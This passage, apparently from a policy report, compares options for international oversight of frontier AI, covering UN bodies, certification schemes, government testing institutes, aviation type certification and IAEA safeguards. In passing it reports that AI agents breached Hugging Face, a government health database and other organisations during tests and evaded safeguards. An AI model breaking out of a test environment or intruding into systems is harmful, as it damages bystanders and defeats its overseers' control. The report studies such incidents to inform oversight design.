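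The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, academics and civil society for up to two days a year. Two co-chairs write a summary, which nobody has to act on. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) previewed the first session, which took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face four days after the session closed. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

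The co-chairs of that second session must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Panel and the Dialogue. The review falls in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the two bodies continue. The review is the obvious occasion to give either body a right to receive incident reports, if governments want that.

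### What the UN plans lost on the way

Earlier UN plans were more ambitious. The *Interim Report* (2023) of the UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose members the Secretary-General appointed, set out seven functions for international governance and ranked them by how "hard" an institution each would need. Building scientific consensus was the softest, while reporting and peer review ranked near the hardest, just below compliance and accountability. The advisers warned that in many countries governance could amount to self-policing by the companies that build and use AI. They wanted binding norms that member states would enforce consistently, and could not rule out a need for global enforcement.

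For monitoring, they suggested that states could report AI incidents much as they report nuclear safety problems to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization. For compliance, they pointed to the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human-rights records, and to the dispute procedures of the World Trade Organization. Even the soft scientific function would have had more reach than the Panel has now, with experts reporting about every six months under arrangements with companies on access to information.

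Four months later, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination published its *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), the work of more than 40 UN entities led by the ITU and UNESCO. The paper called it essential to consider audits, inspections and certification for AI, but urged caution in borrowing from aviation, shipping and nuclear energy because AI development is more decentralised. Its specific recommendations were milder, and included a shared toolbox of existing instruments, better observatories and "sandboxes", controlled settings in which regulators could develop common ways to assess and monitor risk. None of the recommendations would give a UN body new authority over developers or states, which is unsurprising because UN agencies get their mandates from governments.

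The final report of the UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, *Governing AI for humanity* (2024), came out in September and made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards and a global fund. It did not recommend an international AI agency for the time being, but said that a stronger institution, with powers of verification and enforcement, might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. The Advisory Body described the text as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full.

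Governments then negotiated the details of the Panel and the Dialogue. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, consultations began in January 2025, and diplomats went through a first draft and four revisions by mid-July. The final mandates do not provide for incident reporting, emergency response, peer review or access to company information. The advisers had first wanted an assessment every six months, but it became annual, as did the dialogue.

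The UN General Assembly adopted the result without a vote, which is consistent with the argument by Downs and his colleagues that states readily accept arrangements that require almost nothing of them. The United States nevertheless objected when it came to appointing the members. Inquirer quotes Lovelace, an American representative, as saying that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and as calling the selection "nontransparent". Secretary-General António Guterres replied that the 40 members had come from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. Because the Panel has no authority, the objection about ceding authority makes more sense as a warning about what the Panel might become.

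### Reports from companies and governments

The OECD's incident monitor gathers news coverage from around the world and sorts it into events, so it is broad and fast but misses anything journalists have not covered. The OECD's definitions are probably more useful to a future registry than its data. They distinguish an AI incident, in which a system leads to actual harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The message board that OpenAI's responders found on 27 June would arguably have counted as a hazard two weeks before the attack. The OECD also published a common format for incident reports in 2025, but it cannot make companies or governments use it.

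The G7, a group of seven large wealthy democracies, instead asked developers about their practices. Its Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI in October 2023, covering matters such as testing, incident reporting and security. Since 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code, in which companies publicly answer a standard questionnaire about how they follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 20 organisations that took part in the first round.

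Standard questions make it easier to compare companies and notice evasive answers, and published answers can embarrass a company that later turns out to have behaved differently. But nobody audits the answers, and a company loses little by not taking part. A developer could truthfully describe its procedures for isolating test agents and still have staff who let a suspicious test continue, as OpenAI's staff did. The questionnaire covers what a company intends to do, which helps with monitoring but doesn't establish compliance.

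The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, has gone furthest towards binding law. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. It commits governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must apply it to their own public authorities and contractors, but they can choose how to address risks from private companies. They need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it largely excludes research on systems not yet in use. The research exemption matters most here, because the model at the centre of the Hugging Face case was still inside a laboratory.

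Governments that join must report to a Conference of the Parties, the convention's follow-up body, within two years and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss the reports, interpret the text, propose amendments and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Each government must also set up or designate an independent mechanism to oversee compliance, so any real checking would happen within countries. Chayes and Chayes would see this as a sensible managerial design. It is well suited to questions such as whether a benefits office has used AI fairly, but it was not meant to establish what a frontier developer is training.

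UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence covers far more countries but has less legal force. Governments report periodically on what they have done to implement it. UNESCO also helps them assess how ready their laws and institutions are for AI, but this depends on each country's cooperation. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, gave notice in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, which would take it out of even this light reporting.

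The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, can write binding rules on the use of radio frequencies, but its technical standards for AI are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. It does not examine AI systems, and its influence comes mostly from hosting and organising. For example, the first Global Dialogue ran alongside its annual AI summit in Geneva.

### Certificates for companies and products

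The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible for it, how staff assess risks and how they record and correct problems. Companies hire certification firms to audit them and issue certificates, since ISO does not do this itself. The auditors read records and interview staff. A certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit visit each year, and the certification firm can suspend or withdraw it.

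These auditors provide some verification, because they inspect evidence on the company's premises and can refuse to certify. But the company pays them and decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. They also examine the company's procedures, not the behaviour of its models. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In July 2026 it disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests. The breaches don't show that the certificate was wrong, since a company can have a sound testing procedure and still set up a test incorrectly.

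This kind of certificate has the advantage of remaining valid when a model changes. If the company that makes the imaginary model Tern has a certified procedure for reviewing updates, its certificate does not lapse when version 1.1 replaces version 1.0, but the certificate provides no evidence about whether version 1.1 is safe.

The IEEE, the engineering association that wrote the 2023 framework with the Carnegie Council, certifies AI products and services through its CertifAIEd programme, in which assessors examine a system for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. This comes closer to examining the thing that might do harm, but an assessment of one version becomes outdated, as Tern's certificate did. The criteria also have little to do with hacking or escape from a test environment, and both schemes cover only companies that apply.

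### Government testers and the consent they need

Government testing institutes have the technical staff that the other bodies lack. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The institute studies whether models can help with cyberattacks or with dangerous chemistry and biology, and whether users can get around their safety controls. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises its first two years of tests. The time its experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they found some way around the rules of every system they tested.

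The institute gets access through voluntary agreements with companies, which have a good reason to cooperate because it tells them about the weaknesses it finds. It has no authority to stop a release, and its report on trends deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their new models before and after release. The department renamed it in June 2025 and made it companies' main government contact for voluntary testing.

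Consent matters less when a developer publishes a model's weights, because testers can download them. CAISI did this in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. But most of the strongest models are not available for download. Testers can buy access to these only after release, and they get the public version with its filters on.

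Nine governments and the European Commission's AI office formed an international network of testing institutes in November 2024, since renamed to emphasise measurement and evaluation. Members develop common testing methods and run joint tests. The first joint test used an openly downloadable model from Meta. Membership doesn't give one country's institute a right to test another country's models.

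On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the British testing institute test it first, although American testers had received access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. Three weeks later both leading American companies launched further models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House had asked the companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than the official implied or American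 reviewers had already finished testing that model.

Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported the White House's reversal on 12 October. That day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for the change and partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he accepted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond the Mythos case.

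There is a reasonable case for letting American officials look first, because a model that can find unknown security flaws is sensitive to send abroad and a short delay would do little harm to a foreign tester. But the British had no remedy if the delay became permanent. To test a model, a foreign institute needs the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's government, and either can withdraw it without breaking any rule. The White House reportedly needed only to ask. Britain, which has an expert institute and a close alliance with the United States, regained access through lobbying. A country with neither would have had less to bargain with.

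An international verifier would face the same risk. Governments are most likely to withhold access when they have something to hide or when relations are poor, which is when other countries most need the evidence. The verifier's right to test would therefore have to come from an agreement that commits the host government, and others would have to be able to examine any reason for refusing access.

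### Twenty countries ask for verification and the United States refuses

On 21 September 2026, during the dispute over British access, 22 leaders published a joint statement on frontier AI. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway led the effort. The leaders came from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), although some reports said 22 countries. Two were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The others included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

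*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

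The signatories pointed out that AI systems had recently evaded safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that leading scientists and executives feared development could outrun society's ability to manage the risks. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, told the Security Council on 23 September that no country can contain these risks alone. He called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for common standards and faster incident reporting, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models.

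Stubb and Støre deliberately kept the request modest. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that they chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown. Stubb personally favoured a UN body modelled on the IAEA but left the form open, because some governments distrust the UN and he hoped that the United States and China would eventually join. This flexibility makes the statement vague. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency, names no thresholds and makes no test compulsory. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or only training national ones. The text does not mention consequences for a company or state that breaks the rules. Mandatory testing before deployment would also miss internal research models, unless internal use counted as deployment.

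The most important governments did not sign, including the United States, China, Britain and France. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) nevertheless describes China as open to international oversight within the UN framework. France had its own initiative and used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. President Emmanuel Macron also told the Assembly that countries must build "the capacity to audit these models" instead of depending on a few private actors, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

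Türkiye signed the statement and also called for a full UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported a slower pace for frontier AI but feared this would disadvantage poorer countries, warning that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The statement's drafters had anticipated this complaint and asked that all regions get access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed while also discussing a separate "technology stability" board with other leaders, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

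President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'* reports that he compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he regards as exaggerated. His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a fuller case at the Security Council the next day, arguing that the American people's representatives should make the rules for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he said the administration was already working with frontier laboratories on testing and had set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of security flaws. News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*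 (2026) quotes his conclusion that there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures.

Kratsios had already made the same argument in India in February, when he warned against "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Trump also presented AI as a race with China that the United States was winning and had to keep winning.

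The American concern about authoritarian influence has some merit. A body open to every UN member would include governments that use AI for surveillance, and their diplomats would have a say in its budget and staffing. A charter could reduce their influence by keeping technical judgements out of political votes, but it could not eliminate it. The argument that each country should regulate for itself is weaker. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia can punish such an intrusion under its own law, but it has little practical control over how OpenAI tests unreleased models in California.

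Trump's comparison with climate warnings also leaves out the statement's evidence, which concerned things AI systems had already done. The administration moved a little on that point on 9 October, when its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports could supply the facts an international registry needs, if Washington were willing to share them.

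Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch and wants tougher rules, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He would rather have the EU and the United States enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. The UN's record supports him on timing. Governments agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024, and its first report appeared 21 months later, even though the panel has no power over anyone. However, existing law would reach fewer cases than he suggests. California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on such law, came four months after the attack.

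Since September, supporters of international oversight have tried working through smaller groups. Governments, researchers and large AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. Britain wants to use its coming G20 presidency to get members to agree on a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham sees his country as an "honest broker" in this effort. The G20 is a better place than most to reach China and the United States because both are members, but it works by consensus, so either could block the result.

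## Aviation: approving a product that keeps changing

British testers briefly lost access to a new AI model because they had it only by consent. An aircraft manufacturer cannot shut out its regulator in this way. To get a new airliner approved in the United States, a manufacturer must let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspect it and carry out any flight tests needed to judge compliance. The FAA keeps authority over the design for as long as aircraft of that type are in service. Civil aviation probably has the most developed system for checking a product throughout its life, but that system assumes the product changes slowly.

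### From first drawing to grounded fleet

Most countries that build airliners follow similar steps to approve them. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the American version.

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer submits drawings, test reports and calculations, and the FAA issues the certificate if it finds that the design meets the safety standards and has no feature that makes it unsafe. The approved "type design" covers materials and manufacturing processes as well as the shape of the aircraft. It must also contain enough data for the FAA to judge later aircraft by comparison. If a design has a novel feature that the standards do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions meant to achieve an equivalent level of safety.

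A production approval then allows the company to build copies under a quality system that the FAA has accepted. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate stating that it matches the approved design and is in condition for safe operation.

Later changes to the design also need approval. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects safety. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must show that the altered parts, and the areas they affect, meet the rules. A significant change must generally meet current rules, not the older ones under which the FAA first approved the aircraft. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones, so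 a manufacturer cannot easily transform an aircraft through a series of small steps. If a change is so extensive that it requires an almost complete new investigation, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

Once aircraft are in service, the certificate holder must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours, including engine failures, fires and faults that interfere with control. The duty also covers defects that could cause such an event but have not yet, which makes it broader than California's AI incident law. But it shares one of that law's weaknesses, because the 24 hours begin only when the company determines that a reportable failure has occurred.

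When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which can require inspections or repairs, limit how the aircraft is used, or ground a whole fleet. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, an operator who ignores a directive commits a new violation with every flight. A directive still applies if the owner has modified the aircraft. If the modification makes the ordered repair impossible, the owner must get the FAA to approve another remedy.

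Certifying an aircraft and approving changes to it are forms of verification, although the manufacturer produces most of the evidence. In-service reporting is a form of monitoring. Airworthiness directives are mainly a form of enforcement, but the FAA can issue one for an unsafe aircraft even when nobody has broken a rule.

### Who checks the regulators

Airliners cross borders, so governments need some assurance about one another's regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by the 1944 Chicago Convention, sets the common standards. According to Heffernan and Schwartz's chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a standard needs the votes of two-thirds of ICAO's 36-member Council and takes effect unless a majority of the 193 member states disapproves. A state may declare that it will deviate from a standard, but other states may then withhold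 approvals from its airlines.

ICAO audits governments, not airlines or manufacturers. Its auditors ask a state several hundred standard questions about its aviation laws, inspectors, licensing and surveillance, and the state's score is the share of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. ICAO can also send a mandatory information request, which the state has agreed in a signed memorandum to answer. A state that doesn't answer properly can receive an adverse finding for that alone.

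The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". It means that a state is letting someone, such as an airline, use an authorisation without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO gives the technical details to all its members, who decide for themselves how to respond. ATCNews' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026) reports that Zimbabwe cleared a concern about its air navigation services in August 2026.

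ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average audit score of 68.67 percent at the end of 2024, up about six points in ten years. States averaged 78 percent on having the basic laws, but only 63 percent on surveillance and 57 percent on resolving the safety problems they had identified. AI regulators would probably show the same pattern, since passing a law is easier than recruiting inspectors. ICAO reports that fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began in 1999, but it also credits better technology and other measures, so the audits' contribution is hard to isolate.

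Audits of governments go out of date too. La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI* reports that Costa Rica's score fell from 89.7 percent in 2017 to 61.9 percent in late 2025. Its score for personnel licensing fell from 91.3 to about 39 percent. In the eight years between, other countries had only the 2017 score. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 20 audit activities in 2025. At that pace, auditing every member would take almost a decade. The 2025 activities produced 2,862 new findings, while ICAO closed 985. ICAO is considering time limits on old results.

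ICAO cannot punish anyone, so enforcement falls to states that can withhold something from those that don't comply. The FAA puts foreign aviation authorities in Category 1 if they meet ICAO standards and Category 2 if they don't. In May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. The FAA also gave Mexico technical help, and restored its Category 1 rating in September 2023. Crónica's *México, bajo la lupa de EU con nueva evaluación de seguridad aérea* (2026) reports that American auditors returned in August 2026.

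India's case shows how the two levels interact. ICAO raised two significant safety concerns in December 2012 and confirmed in August 2013 that India had resolved them. The concerns still prompted an FAA audit in September 2013, which produced 31 findings, according to India's Ministry of Civil Aviation. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014, mainly because India had too few flight operations inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. India regained Category 1 in April 2015. ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026) reports that the FAA finished another audit on 20 November 2026 and will need at least a few months to announce the outcome.

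The European Union goes further and bans airlines outright. Of the 154 airlines on its list in June 2026, 126 were there because of weak oversight in their home countries, according to TanzaniaInvest's *EU Ban on 34 Tanzania Airlines Remains in Place*. A careful airline can therefore be banned because its home regulator is weak. The EU has also set aside €2 million to help Tanzania improve, combining the assistance that Chayes and Chayes favoured with the penalties that Downs and his colleagues thought necessary.

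Trager (2026) has proposed reviewing governments' regulation of AI in a similar way. The leverage would be weaker in one respect, because an aircraft needs permission to land, while an AI agent can reach a foreign computer without permission.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American ratings put pressure on weak foreign regulators, but they do not help when the FAA itself misses a danger. This happened with the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 as a change to the existing type certificate.

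The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. In the original design it worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During development in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

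The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the enlarged function to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements told the inspector general they did not. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The rule about assumptions that no longer hold was already in force, but it was of little use when the people who had to apply it did not know about the change. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

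On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia after a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered the software. All 189 people on board died. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to such a fault, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

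Regulators usually follow the lead of the country that certified the design, but China was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, on 11 March 2019. Indonesia followed the same day, while the FAA assured other authorities that the aircraft was airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU acted on 12 March. Canada grounded it on 13 March, a few hours before the United States did. ICAO had no power to order any of this. It is encouraging that foreign regulators could protect their own passengers without waiting for the FAA, but they acted only after a second crash and relied more on public evidence than on knowledge of the design.

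The FAA lifted its grounding in November 2020 with a new directive that required new pilot training and software that compared two sensors, activated only once per event and let pilots overpower it. The EU allowed flights again in January 2021 after its own review, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The act also tightened supervision of company employees who do certification work for the FAA, limited what the agency may delegate, and protected whistleblowers.

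### An airworthiness system for AI models

Much of this could carry over to an AI model.

| Aviation step | Function | Closest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Verification | Approval of specific weights together with their filters, permitted tools and conditions of use |
| Production approval | Verification | Checks that every data centre runs the approved version with the approved controls |
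| Approval of design changes | Verification | Review of any update or connection that undermines an assumption behind the approval |
| In-service reporting | Monitoring | A duty to report failures and near misses, including those during internal use |
| Airworthiness directive | Enforcement | An order to disconnect a tool, return to an earlier version or stop running the model |

A "type" would have to cover more than the weights, because the imaginary model Tern no longer matched its certificate as soon as a customer gave it an email account. The approval should therefore list the assumptions it depends on, such as that the model cannot run code outside a closed environment, or that it performs below a set level on tests of hacking skill. Any change that breaks one of these assumptions would reopen the approval. This is a better test than a change in the model's hash, and it resembles the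 proposal to count any event that weakens a developer's safety argument as an incident.

A company that wants to modify another manufacturer's aircraft design can also apply for a supplemental type certificate, and must show that its modification complies. Similarly, a business that gives Tern control of a payment system could be required to have the combination tested. Requiring this of every small customer would be unreasonable, so regulators would have to limit it to powerful tools and dangerous uses.

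The rules for prototypes are perhaps the most useful precedent. An American manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it can test-fly an uncertified aircraft, and it may not fly the aircraft over densely populated areas without special permission. The model at the centre of the Hugging Face break-in was also a prototype. A comparable rule for AI would require a developer to get permission and have its test environment inspected before running its most capable unreleased models as agents. Both rules rest on the principle that a test must not endanger bystanders, though containment would be harder to check than a flight path.

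An AI equivalent of an airworthiness directive would work best when issued by a regulator in the developer's own country, since only that regulator can stop internal use. The 737 MAX is a good reason not to rely on that regulator alone. Other governments would need authority to suspend a model in their own markets, and enough technical information to act after a first accident rather than a second. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, compliance could be much faster than in aviation, because one change would reach every customer.

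Copied model weights are harder to track than aircraft. An aircraft has a registration number, an owner and a need for runways, while a copy of a model can run unseen on rented chips. A directive could still borrow the rule that modifying the product does not remove the obligation. It would then bind anyone who runs a copy or a fine-tuned descendant, and require websites and cloud companies to stop hosting the model. This would reach legitimate businesses and perhaps most large-scale use, but not a criminal group with its own hardware. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the approval before publication. Evaluators would need to test the model as if someone had already removed its safeguards, because someone will soon remove them. The equivalent of production approval would have to require protection against theft of the weights.

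### Updates that regulators approve in advance

An obvious objection to certifying AI as aircraft are certified is that the process is too slow. The FAA allows five years for an airliner's certification before the application lapses, while a developer may update its model every few weeks. A more serious difficulty is that developers cannot work out a model's abilities in advance the way engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will fail. Singer described the tests for AI in both the United States and China as nascent and largely unstandardised. The FAA's special conditions for novel features also presuppose an established level of safety to match, which AI lacks.

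Regulators can partly address this problem by approving changes before anyone makes them. Aviation already does this on a small scale, since the FAA can agree on a method for approving minor changes before the manufacturer submits any supporting data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed the idea further for devices that contain AI. Congress confirmed the agency's authority to do so in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance two years later.

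A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will collect data, retrain, and test and release the changes, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, an early version of the scheme, illustrates the limit with software that raises an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retraining also enables the software to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer cannot simply start advertising this, because the FDA has not reviewed that use.

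For Tern, a plan could allow fine-tuning within a compute limit, with no new tools and no weakening of the filters. An external evaluator would check that each version scored below agreed thresholds on tests of hacking and biological knowledge. Comparing each version with the one originally approved, not just its predecessor, would stop small changes from adding up unnoticed. A new large training run, a new kind of tool or a score above a threshold would trigger a full review. Developers would need to automate most of the testing, and evaluators would have to spot-check it, because a company that classifies its own changes has the same incentive Boeing had.

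This would answer most of the objection about speed, since routine updates could proceed without waiting for a regulator. It would do much less about unpredictability. The intensive care software has one job, so a hospital can count its false alarms and missed emergencies, but a general-purpose model has no such short list of results to check, and the ceilings apply only to abilities that somebody thought to test. A developer could follow its plan exactly and still release a model with a dangerous skill that nobody had looked for. Reporting and directives could limit the damage if the model ran on the developer's servers, but not once its weights were public, so advance approval of updates makes sense only for models that the developer can still withdraw.

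## Nuclear safeguards: one body verifies, another enforces

Unlike ICAO, which audits governments and leaves the aircraft to national regulators, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants to count fuel, take samples and install cameras. Governments founded it in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and limit military ones. Its main task now comes from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which every member except the five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the agency's system for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. The agency is good at establishing facts about nuclear material, but other bodies decide what happens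 to a state that breaks the rules.

### How the agency reaches a conclusion

Verification starts with declarations. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for NPT members without nuclear weapons, a state reports the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. It also describes the design of each facility and how material moves through it. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, the state must update this description whenever it plans a relevant modification, at any stage from construction to decommissioning, so the agency can adapt its inspections before the plant changes.

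Inspectors then check the plant's accounts. For each accounting period they compare the material that should be there with the material that is:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and ends with 518 kg, 2 kg are missing. This doesn't prove theft, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement contains some error. The agency has to judge whether such causes explain the whole gap, which is hard in a very large plant. An error of 0.1 percent on 8 tonnes of plutonium a year comes to 8 kg, which the agency considers enough for a bomb.

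Operators can also falsify the accounts. The glossary describes several tricks inspectors must anticipate, such as replacing real fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors therefore measure material themselves, check seals on containers, review camera footage and collect samples that can contain traces of undeclared work.

IAEA analysts also use information from outside the agency. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database that collects news reports, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts containing chosen keywords twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and ranks its relevance, and the analyst for that country then confirms or discards it. Governments can also give the agency information about one another.

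Krawec groups the evidence into three streams: what the state provides, what the agency collects through its own inspections, and everything else. The agency compares all three for each state roughly once a year. A government that hides a shipment of uranium could therefore be exposed by the exporter's records, satellite images or traces on a laboratory wall, as well as by its own accounts.

The agency uses this evidence to judge whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. Accounting mostly tests correctness. Testing completeness is harder because it means searching for things the state has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses this distinction as the starting point for its framework. The distinction is useful for AI because a developer could report three training runs accurately and leave out a fourth.

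### Detection goals in kilograms and weeks

A promise not to divert nuclear material is hard to test until someone decides how much missing material matters and how soon inspectors should notice. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

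For uranium, the amount depends on enrichment. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The agency counts uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
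| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
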